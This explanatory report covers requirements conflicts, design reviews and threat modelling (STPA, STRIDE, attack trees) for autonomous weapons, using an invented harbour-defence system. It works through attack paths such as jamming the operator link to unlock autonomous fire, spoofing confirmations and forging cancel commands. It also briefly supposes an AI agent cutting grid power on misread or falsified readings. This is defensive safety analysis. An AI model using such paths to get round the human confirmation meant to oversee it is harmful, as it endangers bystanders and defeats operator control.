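# Security requirements, threat models and design review for autonomous systems that can kill or cause catastrophe

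## What is reviewed, and the conflict a review must find

A design review is a formal meeting at which engineers present what they plan to build, or have built, and people with the power to stop the project decide whether it may continue. Aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants all go through such reviews. Review is hardest when the machine can kill people, or do other great and permanent harm, without a person approving the particular act. One example is an autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets with no further step by an operator once someone has activated it. A program with the power to shut down an electricity grid raises similar questions. Both have catastrophic authority, which means the technical ability and the permission to take an action that would cause very large harm that nobody could undo.

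People want such a machine to do its job when it can't reach anyone, and they also want somebody to check before it does anything terrible. These requirements look compatible when they are on separate pages of a specification, often written by separate teams. A review has to find the circumstances in which they conflict.

### A harbour under attack

The harbour in this example is an invention, and so are its figures. Its defence system intercepts uncrewed attack craft: small, fast boats full of explosives with nobody aboard. The system detects a craft 6 km out. The craft approaches at 50 metres a second, and the last useful interception is at 1 km. That leaves

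(6,000 m − 1,000 m) ÷ 50 m/s = 100 seconds.

Everything has to happen in that time, from identifying the boat to getting the interceptor to it. If a person is involved in the decision, the system also has to show that person the situation and get an answer back. The boat reaches the harbour twenty seconds after crossing the 1 km line.

The specification includes these two requirements:

> The system shall defend the harbour when communications fail.

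> An operator shall confirm every target.

An act-independently requirement means the system has to complete its task when no approval arrives. A verify-first requirement means a stated check has to succeed before the system acts.

Each requirement is reasonable on its own. The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Wins "World's First" Unmanned-Vessel Naval Battle* (2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine both send explosive boats against each other's ports and that both have struggled to stop them. A defence that an enemy can switch off by jamming a radio link offers little protection. But harbours are also full of civilians and civilian boats. The Maritime Executive's *30 Reported Injured in USV Attack on Port of Sochi* (2026) describes a strike on the Russian resort in which one apparent blast site was a hotel beachfront about 1,000 yards from the commercial port, with people on foot in the area.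 Russian officials reported as many as 30 injuries. Bystanders like these are a reason for both requirements, because they are exposed to the attack if the defence fails and may be in the line of fire if it picks the wrong boat.

Suppose the link to the operator fails while a craft is approaching, before the operator has confirmed it as a target. The system cannot satisfy both requirements as written, because firing would engage an unconfirmed target and waiting would fail to defend the harbour while communications are down.

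The invented boat, at 50 metres a second (97 knots), is faster than at least one real counterpart. The K3 Scout, a British-made boat that has taken part in at least one strike on a Russian vessel, has a top speed of about 55 knots (28 metres a second), according to The Maritime Executive's *UK-Made Drone Boat Was Used in Strike on Russian Supply Ship* (2026). At that speed, the same harbour would have just under three minutes. The extra time would help an operator who can see the picture and answer, but not one whose link is down, unless the link comes back.

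### Requirements, hazards and threats

A requirement states something the system has to do or a limit it has to keep, usually with the word "shall". NASA's *Systems Engineering Processes and Requirements* (2023) reserves "shall" for mandatory actions and uses "should" for recommended good practice. The choice between the two words can therefore hide or create a conflict. If the harbour's specification said "an operator should confirm every target", the contradiction would disappear, but the specification would no longer guarantee that a person looks before the system fires.

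Safety requirements come from an analysis of what could go wrong. The *STPA Handbook*, the manual of a hazard-analysis method called STPA, defines a loss as anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, such as a death, a wrecked ship or a failed mission. It defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Separating the two helps designers focus on what they can control. The designers of a nuclear power station cannot control the wind, but they can control a release of radioactive material, so they treat the release as the hazard and design against it.

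In this method, an engineer turns a hazard into a requirement by inverting it. One hazard for the harbour is that an attack craft reaches the 1 km line before the system intercepts it. Another is that the system fires on a vessel that is not an attack craft. Inverting the first gives a duty to act, and inverting the second gives a duty to hold fire until somebody or something has checked. The conflict between these duties results from doing the analysis properly, even when nothing has been drafted carelessly.

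The analysis will reveal this conflict provided the analysts count a failure to act as a hazard. The *STPA Handbook* includes an uncrewed aircraft that does not complete its surveillance mission among its sample hazards. By contrast, the US military's safety standard, as quoted in SEBoK's *System Safety*, ties a hazard to an unplanned event that ends in death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. A missed interception can fit that definition, but an analyst has to think of it first. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives five example mishaps. Four are accidental firing, firing on unintended targets, a system damaging itself with its own weapon, and a collision. Only the fifth, abnormal operation or degraded performance, could cover a weapon that fails to fire when it should. A team that worked from this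 list alone could easily record the danger of wrongful firing in the harbour case and miss the danger of failing to fire.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs autonomous weapons, defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The definition expressly excludes reaching the lowest possible risk by "never engaging targets". The directive does not specify how much risk of unintended engagement is acceptable, so somebody has to decide this for each weapon.

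A hazard can arise without anyone intending harm, while a threat involves someone or something that could defeat the system. A threat model is a written account of what needs protecting, who or what could defeat it, by which paths, and what its writers have assumed. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attacking and the defending side. *What is threat modeling?*, from the Threat Modeling Manifesto by fifteen practitioners, reduces the exercise to asking what the team is building, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did enough. Safety engineers and security engineers have often treated hazards and threats separately. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) groups both under "adversity", its term for any condition that can cause the loss of something valuable.

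Security analysis matters a good deal for the harbour, because an attacker who can jam the radio link will jam it during the attack. That makes a link failure during an attack the most likely case. A safety analyst might miss this by multiplying the chance of a radio failure by the chance of an attack and concluding that the two will almost never coincide. An enemy who learns that the system fires without confirmation whenever the link drops could also jam the link and let a fishing boat wander in, so that the system fires on it.

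An acceptance criterion is a measurable condition that the design or the finished system must meet to pass review. "Shall defend the harbour" is not one, because no test result could clearly contradict it. A criterion would specify the number of craft, the state of the link, the distance by which interception must happen, and the share of trials in which it must succeed. Reviewers also need to know the hazards to tell which requirements are missing, and they need the threat model to decide the conditions for the trials.

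### Two meanings of "verify"

Engineers in this field use "verify" in two senses, sometimes in the same document. The first is a check made during operation, before the system does something. The Department of Defense uses this sense when it advises whoever controls an uncrewed vehicle to verify its state before starting a task. The second is engineering verification, which means showing that a built system meets its written requirements. This happens on test ranges and in laboratories, mostly before the system enters service.

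Confusing them can produce false comfort. The harbour's engineers might run hundreds of trials and show that the system never fires until an operator presses the button. This would verify the confirmation requirement in the engineering sense, but the trials would not show whether operators confirm the right boats, or whether a confirmation can arrive at all when the link is down. The opposite mistake is to assume that a system that identifies every boat correctly will pass engineering verification, when it could still fail by taking longer than the 100 seconds allowed.

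Engineering verification is also limited because it takes the requirements as given. One tester can cut the link, send in target boats and confirm that the system defends the harbour. Another can leave the link up and confirm that the system waits for the operator each time. Both tests pass, but the contradiction lies in a combination that neither test includes and that the specification gives no reason to test.

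In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Nancy Leveson (2026), a safety engineer at MIT, argues that software usually does harm in this way. Software does not wear out as a valve does. It does what its developers intended, but that turns out to be dangerous where people use it. She writes that most losses involving software result from errors in the requirements: wrong or incomplete assumptions about how the system will operate, or situations that nobody provided for. In the harbour, the radar, the software and the interceptor could all work as specified and still let the craft through.

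### What each review can still change

DAU's *Technical Reviews and Audits*, a guide from the US military's school for procurement staff, gives the usual order of reviews in US defence programmes: requirements, functions, preliminary design, critical design and verification of the finished system. Several of these reviews end by setting a baseline, a formally approved version that the team can then change only through a formal procedure, so fewer changes are easy to make after each one.

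At the requirements review, the developer has to show that it understands what the system must do and is ready to start designing. Only documents exist at this point, so the harbour's owners can still rewrite either sentence to specify which communications they mean or to ask for detection further out than 6 km. That would take some meetings and perhaps a more expensive radar. The functional review then settles what functions the system needs and how the team will test them. The government normally takes control of the functional baseline after this review, so any later change needs the customer's agreement as well as the engineers'.

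By the end of the preliminary design review, the basic architecture is complete. The engineers have decided where the operator sits, what connects the operator to the weapon, and which part of the system holds the authority to fire. They can still alter the details of each part easily, but moving that authority to another part forces changes to the parts around it. Since 2023, NASA has required its projects to fix their plans for verification and validation by this stage (validation checks whether the system is the one its users need). If such a project has missed a contradiction in its requirements, the contradiction now enters the test plan too, as two separate tests. For US weapons outside the major programmes, formal development begins after this review, and some autonomous weapons need approval from top defence officials before that development can begin.

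The critical design review examines detailed design documents and confirms that the design is stable. At this point, screen layouts, software settings and training are still fairly cheap to change, but adding a second communications link probably isn't cheap, because it means reopening finished work. DAU warns that when a programme designs and builds in parallel to save time, reopening a design can mean rework and scrapped material.

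The verification review compares the real system's performance with its specification, and fielding puts the system into operational use. The changes that are still easy by then are mostly to written rules about where and when the system may operate, who may operate it, and what they do in an emergency. Software changes are harder than they look, because the Department of Defense requires new testing of those made after the initial operational tests, to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. The easiest remedy for the harbour's conflict at this point is a new instruction to the operators, but that would not resolve it, because a confirmation cannot be sent over a dead link.

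Leveson calls late changes to requirements extremely expensive, enough to sink a project. Many engineers believe more generally that any problem takes more effort to fix the longer it stays in a system. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested that belief in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, using 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, and found no consistent or substantial rise in effort. Their finding is a reason for reviewers to be wary of anyone who quotes a fixed multiplier for late fixes. It applies only weakly to the harbour, though, because these were software projects and the harbour's conflict may need different equipment in a different place. The expense of a late change probably depends on how much people have already built, bought and approved based on the old requirement, which varies from project to project.

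Contract incentives also affect whether a review finds anything, because they often depend on completing the review. DAU cautions that some participants will want to call a review complete as soon as possible. Leveson describes the same pressure late in a project, when a serious discovery would be so unwelcome that safety work becomes a search for evidence that the design is safe. She cites the official report on the 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan, which criticised the aircraft's safety assurance on these grounds.

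### The same conflict outside weapons

The directive on autonomy in weapons does not apply to cyberspace capabilities or to autonomous systems that are not weapons, but the same engineering problem arises in them. Designers of a nuclear command system, for example, must ensure that a valid order always gets through and that nothing else ever causes a launch.

In vehicles, the conflict can depend on a single moment. An aircraft that abandons its take-off must brake hard, but one that has passed its decision speed, V1, must not brake, because too little runway remains to stop. The *STPA Handbook* lists both too little braking in the first case and any braking in the second as hazards of the same aircraft. A known speed separates these two duties, but an automated car that loses contact with its remote helpers in the middle of a junction has no such threshold.

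Industrial plants often rely on people for the check. Leveson recounts that safety at the Texas City refinery, where there was an explosion after a tower was overfilled, depended on operators acting correctly and in time, even though their control board did not give them accurate information. Requiring a person to confirm each step would have helped little there. She also describes the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant, where features that designers had deliberately put into the control software made the chemical reaction harder for operators to control.

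AI agents, programs that use an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through other software, can bring the same conflict into places that have never had a weapons review. Suppose a utility gives an agent permission to disconnect parts of its grid. If the grid is close to collapse, the agent may have only seconds to cut off some districts and save the rest, and the grid failure may have cut off contact with the control room. If the agent has misread its instruments, or an intruder has fed it false readings, the same action needlessly blacks out a hospital. The utility will want the agent to act in the first case and ask in the second, but the agent may be unable to tell which case it is in.

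## State exactly what the system may do without approval

Calling the harbour's defence "autonomous" leaves open whether it may fire at a boat nobody has looked at, how many interceptors it may use, and what happens if the commander changes her mind. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who used to work on these questions at the Pentagon, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026) that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is. The answer depends on both the technology and the choices people make when they use it.

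An engineer can go further and replace the word in the specification with a table that has one row for each action the system can take.

### An authority table for the harbour

The figures below are as invented as the harbour.

| Action | Trigger | Who or what approves | Authority limits | How someone withdraws permission | At expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track a boat and sound the alarm | Radar contact within 6 km | The tracking software | Any number of boats; no power to launch | The operator switches the function off | No expiry |
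| Launch at a confirmed boat | The operator confirms that radar track | The operator on duty | That boat only, before the 1 km line; one interceptor; 30 seconds | The operator presses "cancel" | Hold fire and ask again |
| Launch at an unconfirmed boat (draft) | No contact with the operator for 5 seconds, and a boat heading in at 40 m/s or more | The harbour commander, in advance | Closed channel only; two interceptors; 10 minutes from loss of contact | A guard turns a key at the launcher | Hold fire until contact returns |

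The last row is a draft because the harbour's owners still have to decide whether to allow it at all. Writing it down has already exposed a mistake that nobody could have spotted in "shall defend the harbour when communications fail". The speed threshold is too high for the real K3 Scout, which would never trigger it at about 28 metres a second. Lowering the threshold to 25 metres a second would catch the Scout, but also any racing powerboat that strayed into the channel.

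A confirmation expires after 30 seconds because radar can confuse two boats whose paths cross. Without a limit, the system could fire at one boat much later, using a confirmation the operator gave for another. A boat moving at 50 metres a second covers 1,500 metres in 30 seconds, so an operator who confirms it at 4 km has approved a shot no closer than 2.5 km.

Expiry matters even more once the radio link is down, because the commander can no longer cancel the permission and only the clock or the guard's key can end it. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons requires a system to complete each engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. A system that cannot do so must stop or get further input from the operator, and with no link it can only stop. A short limit isn't automatically safe, because an enemy who knew the permission lasted ten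 minutes could jam the radio for eleven and then send the boats.

Armed forces already have a compact way to fill in the limits column. The Blaze Media opinion piece *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026) describes the three "weapons control statuses" that US air defence crews use. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. The piece proposes applying the same statuses to autonomous weapons, with "hold" in a crowded city and a looser status in a strait with little civilian traffic.

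The harbour's confirmed launches fit "hold". The draft row is harder to classify because speed and heading are weak grounds for a positive identification. If the owners called it "tight", they would be promising more reliable identification than the trigger provides, but calling it "free" would mean accepting that a fast boat with a broken transponder is a target.

### The labels in the US directive

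Under the directive, a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself after activation is autonomous even if an operator can override it. Operator-supervised systems are autonomous weapons whose operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

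A specific target group is a discrete set of things, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, and not a general class, such as one model of tank. An operator who picks out "the four boats now passing the north buoy" has selected a specific target group. If the operator instead enters "explosive boats" and the weapon searches for boats that match, the weapon is autonomous.

By these definitions, the harbour's system is semi-autonomous when it launches at a confirmed boat and autonomous when it launches at an unconfirmed one. The second case is hard to call operator-supervised, because the operator is out of reach and the guard with the key may not be able to see the boat. This matters because the directive exempts some operator-supervised defences of this kind from senior review, the approval by top officials that other autonomous weapons need.

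A weapon can be labelled semi-autonomous even if nobody supervises it after launch. In Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes a pilot who fires a missile at what the pilot believes is an enemy radar. The missile flies some distance, switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. The radar could be on top of a school, and nobody is supervising the missile, but Horowitz still classes it as semi-autonomous. The directive allows this label for "fire and forget" weapons when crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the targets they selected.

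His example of an autonomous weapon is the Phalanx, a ship's gun. When too many missiles are coming in, an operator can switch on an algorithm that picks targets and shoots them down. The Phalanx is autonomous even if a sailor is standing by to switch it off, so a weapon labeled "autonomous" may be more closely supervised than one with a less alarming label.

### When the approver is software

The harbour's specification requires an operator to confirm every target, and the directive defines an operator as a person. Similar terms in other documents do not always refer to a person. In the Department of Defense's 2021 safety guide for uncrewed systems, a "command entity" is a human with authority over the system, who can authorise a "control entity" to carry out commands and can revoke or transfer that authorisation. A control entity may be a human or software. Once authorised, it can authorise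 another control entity, and can revoke or transfer that authorisation at any time. The guide uses "operator" only for a human control entity.

Suppose an engineer tidying the harbour's documents changes "an operator shall confirm every target" to "a control entity shall confirm every target". A second program that compares the radar picture with a camera image would then satisfy the requirement. That program might be a better check than a tired operator, but the new wording no longer requires a person to confirm each target, and a reviewer could easily mistake the change for a stylistic edit.

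If one control entity can authorise another, a commander might hand control to a planning program, which then hands it to the launcher's own computer. The approval column should therefore name the person or program at the end of the chain and state whether it may delegate further. The withdrawal column should also account for delegation, because if the commander withdraws permission from the planning program, the harbour's engineers have to make sure that the launcher loses it too.

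### How much checking the software needs

The entry in the approval column also affects how thoroughly engineers must examine the software. The directive requires autonomous weapons to follow MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety. For each hazard, engineers work out how much control the software has over it. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) sets out five categories of control. The right-hand column below gives the "criticality index" it assigns to each category when the hazard is catastrophic, which includes any hazard that could kill someone.

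| Category | What the software does | Index for a catastrophic hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no planned way for a control entity to detect a problem and intervene | 1 |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 |
| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant independent safeguards | 2 |
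| 4, influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 |
| 5, no safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 |

An index of 1 is the strictest and requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. Index 2 doesn't require the code analysis, index 3 doesn't require the design analysis either, and index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. The index also depends on the severity of the hazard. Category 2 software has an index of 1 for a catastrophic hazard but 2 for a "critical" one, such as a hazard that could cause a permanent partial disability.

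"Autonomous" has a narrower meaning here than in the directive, and a weapons programme has to use both documents. A gun that picks its own targets while an operator has time to stop it is autonomous under the directive, but its software might belong in category 2. The directive calls a fire-and-forget missile semi-autonomous, but the missile's homing software would probably fall into category 1 unless something independent could abort the flight.

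*Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would cause an event, to analyse inadvertent launch in a fictitious launcher. Smith assumes that each hardware part fails once in 10,000 times and that an operator errs once in 1,000. He assumes that the software always fails, because the standard rejects estimating software failure rates from past records as engineers do for hardware. The chance of an inadvertent launch is still only about one in a million, because other safeguards would also have to fail. He puts the software in category 2. Because an inadvertent launch could kill someone, that category gives an index of 1, and the team has to analyse everything down to the code.

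The result depends heavily on the assumptions. When Smith assumes the software fails one time in ten instead of every time, the same launcher moves to category 3, and the team would not have to analyze the code. His examples for categories 2 and 3 also have the same probability, one in 100 million, so probability alone cannot always determine the category.

The same sum is simple for the harbour if the operator is the only safeguard against firing at the wrong boat. While the link is up, the chance of a wrongful launch is

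1 (software fails) × 0.001 (operator errs) = 0.001.

When the link is down and the draft row applies, no operator can catch the error, so the answer is 1 and the firing software is in category 1. If the same software serves both rows, the team should rate it for the worse one. The operator's good record on ordinary days does not justify a more lenient rating.

Smith suggests that programmes can lower a category by adding hardware controls or a check by the operator, and may save money because less analysis is needed. He accepts that this isn't always feasible. The only hazard of his launcher is firing by accident, but the standard counts a function as safety-critical if either its incorrect operation or its failure to operate would directly cause a serious mishap. For the harbour, an added confirmation makes a wrongful launch less likely, but it can also go wrong while a real attack boat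 is approaching. The team needs a rating for each hazard, and a change that improves one rating may worsen the other.

A new edition of MIL-STD-882 may eventually change the categories. DeLuca (2024) reported that a technical working group had identified 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E and that edition F would follow only if recommended and approved. Edition E still seems to be in force. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the amended version of September 2023 as the most current. The Department of the Air Force's local safety rules, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), dated 1 May 2026, still refer to edition E.

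### The dispute over "autonomous" and "in the loop"

Experts disagree about how to classify even weapons that have existed for decades. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) concludes that anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, meet a broad definition of autonomous weapons, versions of which the US Department of Defense, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch all use. Horowitz calls the same missiles semi-autonomous.

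Much of the trouble comes from the word "select". In Horowitz's example, one could say that the pilot selected the radar by launching the missile at it, or that the missile selected it when its seeker found a radar. In a working paper, Sari (2026) finds no authoritative or universally accepted account of what selecting a target involves, although most definitions depend on it. A United Nations expert group hasn't settled the matter either. It adopted a report on 4 September 2026 after three years of sessions, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Horowitz and Kahn point out that the group has agreed on how to characterise these weapons but has not yet defined them.

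*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the US definitions while keeping their structure. Tan thinks people routinely confuse the terms, and he wants tighter wording on target groups and new AI platforms. The harbour example supports him on target groups. "The boats in the northern channel" is a discrete group when the operator says it, but if two more boats enter a minute later, the directive's definition doesn't make clear whether the operator has selected them too.

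The definitions may change soon. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but Horowitz and Kahn still linked to the 2023 text in mid-October.

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how US forces choose targets but did not publish it, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in June. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and anticipates a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always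 in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

The two statements can both be true, since the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present. The official's claim about AI is harder to reconcile with the Phalanx gun, which has been able to pick and hit its own targets since the 1980s. The claim is true only if the gun's algorithm doesn't count as AI, but Horowitz calls such algorithms "good old-fashioned AI".

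An engineer also can't tell from "in the loop" what to build. If a person has to initiate each launch in the harbour, the operator has at most 100 seconds to press a button, and the boat gets through if nobody does. If the software initiates the launch and a person monitors it, the interceptor leaves at once. If the flight takes, say, 20 seconds, the operator has 20 seconds to notice a mistake and call off the interceptor. If nobody reacts, it hits whatever it was aimed at.

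## Build the threat model from the harmful action backwards

A security team that starts from the attacker can soon have more threats than it can consider. *Model-based Threat and Risk Assessment for Systems Design* (Shaked and Reich, 2021) describes a method that Israel Aerospace Industries has applied to more than ten systems, including missiles and radars. Loading a public catalogue of attack patterns into the method's software gave the analyst over 500 threats to consider. A catalogue like that can't show which threats would lead to a death in this harbour.

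The alternative is to start from the harm. The team lists the unacceptable outcomes, draws the loop of people and equipment that controls the weapon, and marks where outsiders can reach into it. It then lists the enemies and accidents that could disturb the loop and traces paths from them to those outcomes. Finally, it records its assumptions and turns the results into requirements.

Most of this order comes from STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard-analysis method introduced earlier. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that analysts can begin STPA early enough to influence the design. They can also apply it to a system already in service.

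### Outcomes and the control loop

The harbour's owners might agree on three losses:

- An attack boat explodes among people or ships.
- The harbour's own weapons kill or injure somebody who was not attacking.
- The enemy learns how to get past the defence.

The losses analysts choose determine what they will notice. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, describe how the US Missile Defense Agency used a version of STPA, and illustrate it with a fictional missile interceptor. The hazard in their example is an inadvertent launch. One of the commands they examine, "fire enable", allows the launch station to accept orders for a live shot. If that command never arrives, no launch takes place, so they set the case aside as a possible "mission assurance" concern. That is correct for their hazard, but a harbour team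 that borrowed their analysis would briefly dismiss the failure to fire.

The harbour's control loop starts with a radar and a camera that watch the channel. Software combines their data and decides whether a boat meets the conditions for firing, and the launcher and its interceptors carry out the decision. The operator sees the radar track over a radio link and sends back "confirm" or "cancel". The loop closes when the radar shows what happened to the boat.

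The harbour commander also belongs in the drawing because she sets the standing permissions. The guard with the key belongs there too. Pereira and colleagues likewise extend their loop up to commanders, who control operators through orders and training. One of their examples is a cut in training that leaves operators unable to prevent an accidental launch.

The next step is to identify the trust boundaries, the lines where part of the system receives information or commands from a source it should not automatically trust. The radio link and the radar beam each cross one. The radar beam is easy to overlook because there is no cable to draw, but anybody who can put an object in the water can put a track on the operator's screen.

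Even a network with no outside connection has a boundary that people carry things across. Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2024), in *Security Modelling for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a six-month intrusion adapted from one author's professional experience. The attackers took over an engineer's computer, and the engineer's USB stick carried their malware into an isolated control network, where it later suppressed the alarms and manipulated the equipment.

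### Four ways to get "engage" wrong

In STPA, analysts take each command in the loop and ask how it could cause harm under four headings. Let the harbour's "engage" command cover everything from the launch until the interceptor hits or the system calls it off, and suppose the flight takes 20 seconds. A boat moving at 50 metres a second covers 1,000 metres in that time. To hit it at the 1 km line, the launcher has to fire while the boat is still 2 km out, which is

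(6,000 m − 2,000 m) ÷ 50 m/s = 80 seconds after detection.

| How "engage" goes wrong | Example in the harbour | Requirement that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The software attaches a confirmation to the wrong radar track, and the launcher fires at a pilot boat | Fire only at the boat that the operator confirmed |
| Not given when needed | An attack boat approaches, no confirmation arrives, and the launcher holds fire | Engage every attack boat, whether or not the link works |
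| Given too early or too late | The launcher fires while a ferry is crossing the line of flight, or fires at 90 seconds and hits the boat 500 m from the harbour | Fire only on a clear line, and within 80 seconds of detection |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A wave hides the boat for a second and the software abandons the shot, or the operator cancels and the interceptor flies on | Keep the track through short gaps, and abort within one second of "cancel" |

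The 90-second shot exposes a mistake in the authority table, which permits a confirmed launch "before the 1 km line". At 90 seconds the boat is 1.5 km out, so the launch is allowed even though the hit will be well inside the line. The owners need to apply the limit to the hit.

Pereira and colleagues found that the fourth heading made no sense for "fire enable", because it is a single signal with nothing to stop or continue. The heading does make sense for an interceptor that someone can call off in flight. They also value the method because the analysis is complete once the team has been through every command. In the harbour, those commands include "cancel", which people might skip because it looks harmless. An enemy who could forge it could disarm the defence just as a boat came in.

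### An enemy who never breaks in

To find what could cause each failure, the analysts check each part of the control loop. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) provides a checklist for this that includes missing or wrong inputs, delayed feedback, conflicting commands, and a controller whose picture of the world is out of date. For example, the "engage" command might not be given because the radar loses the boat among the waves, the operator is looking at another boat, the confirmation arrives after 80 seconds, or an enemy jams the link.

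The jammer only has to transmit noise, which requires no password and no installed software. Every part of the defence works as designed, but the launcher waits for a confirmation that never comes, and the boat gets through. A threat list made up only of intrusions would probably include someone who takes control of the launcher and fires it, but it would omit the jammer because he never enters the system.

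STRIDE, a method that Microsoft developed for software, accounts for an attacker. Analysts diagram how data moves between the parts of the system, mark the trust boundaries, and look for six categories of threat, whose initials form the name.

| Category | Example in the harbour |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | An enemy sends a confirmation that appears to come from the operator |
| Tampering | Somebody alters the boat's speed on its way from the radar to the software |
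| Repudiation | An operator denies having confirmed a target, and no log can settle it |
| Information disclosure | The enemy learns that the draft permission lasts ten minutes |
| Denial of service | The enemy jams the link |
| Elevation of privilege | A program that may only track boats gains permission to launch |

*Toward Better Use of Cyber Threat Models in Defence Environments* (Johnson and Karafili, 2026) also classifies telemetry jamming as denial of service, in a worked example about supply drones. But "link unavailable" is only the first step on the path to harm. When an office system goes down, people mostly wait, whereas in the harbour the result depends on what the launcher does without a confirmation. If it holds fire, the attack boat gets through. If the owners have adopted the draft row of the authority table, jamming the link instead gives the launcher permission to fire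 at boats that nobody has confirmed.

An attack tree is a good way to see what an attacker would need to exploit that permission. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and keeps breaking it down into steps, noting which are alternatives and which the attacker must combine.

To make the harbour system fire at a civilian boat, an attacker needs three conditions to hold. The link must stay down for at least five seconds, a civilian boat must enter the closed channel, and the radar must show that boat heading in at 40 m/s or more. The radar could show that speed either because the boat really is that fast or because the attacker has corrupted the reading.

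An ordinary fishing boat that wanders in is far too slow to meet the draft rule's speed threshold. Lowering the threshold to 25 metres a second would make the attack much easier, because the enemy would only have to wait for a racing powerboat.

A tree covers only the goals someone thought to write at the top. Pereira and colleagues make a similar complaint about fault trees, the equivalent in safety engineering. They say the method doesn't help analysts decide which events to include, so the result depends on the analyst's experience.

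### What happens when people compare the methods

*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022) applies the three methods to the same model of a ship. STPA-Sec, the security variant of STPA, keeps the same steps but counts deliberate attacks among the causes of an unsafe command. CORAS relies on diagrams of how threats spread, which experts usually fill in by brainstorming.

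With STPA-Sec, the researchers found 17 ways in which a command to start a ballast pump could become unsafe. Several involved a compromised engine controller, but the method did not show how an attacker would compromise it. STRIDE was good at listing how attackers could do this, but it left out safety risks and the physical side of the ship. The researchers suggest using the threats found with STRIDE as input to the other two methods.

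*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) reviews earlier work and concludes that analysts using STPA-Sec may also overlook confidentiality, because a leak need not make any command unsafe at the time. For example, an enemy could learn the ten-minute limit in the harbour weeks before exploiting it. Asking STRIDE's question about information disclosure at each trust boundary is a simple way to fill this gap.

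STPA compares well on attacks that do lead to unsafe commands. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) compared its own analysis of vehicle software updates with an existing attack tree. All ten attack methods in the tree matched at least one STPA scenario, and some STPA scenarios had no counterpart in the tree. The *STPA Handbook* states that in every evaluation STPA found all the causes that older hazard analyses found and many more. But Leveson, who developed STPA, co-wrote the handbook, and the older analyses it names are safety methods such as fault trees, not STRIDE.

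Comparisons of this sort usually count scenarios on paper, but a longer list is better only if the extra entries are real. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) gave 45 master's students, nearly all in pairs, about two hours to analyse a home monitoring system, then checked their entries against a list of valid threats. The average team found between five and six correct threats. Only about 40% of each team's entries were correct, although the markers also rejected entries without a proper description. One team listed 70 threats, of which seven were correct.

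In the original experiment, which had larger teams and more time, the figure was about 60%. In both experiments the students found fewer repudiation and elevation of privilege threats than threats in the other categories. That is worrying for a weapon, because elevation of privilege could let a program that is only permitted to watch gain permission to shoot. Professionals would probably do better, but the replication does not show by how much, or how many threats the students missed.

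The evidence on attack trees is more limited. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) summarises two studies in which people found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases, short accounts of how somebody might abuse a system. In one study, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

For the harbour, it makes sense to use STPA for the overall structure, STRIDE at each trust boundary, and attack trees for the few paths that need several steps. Because the students' results varied so much, having two groups work separately and then compare their lists may matter as much as the choice of method.

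### Looking for what the team left out

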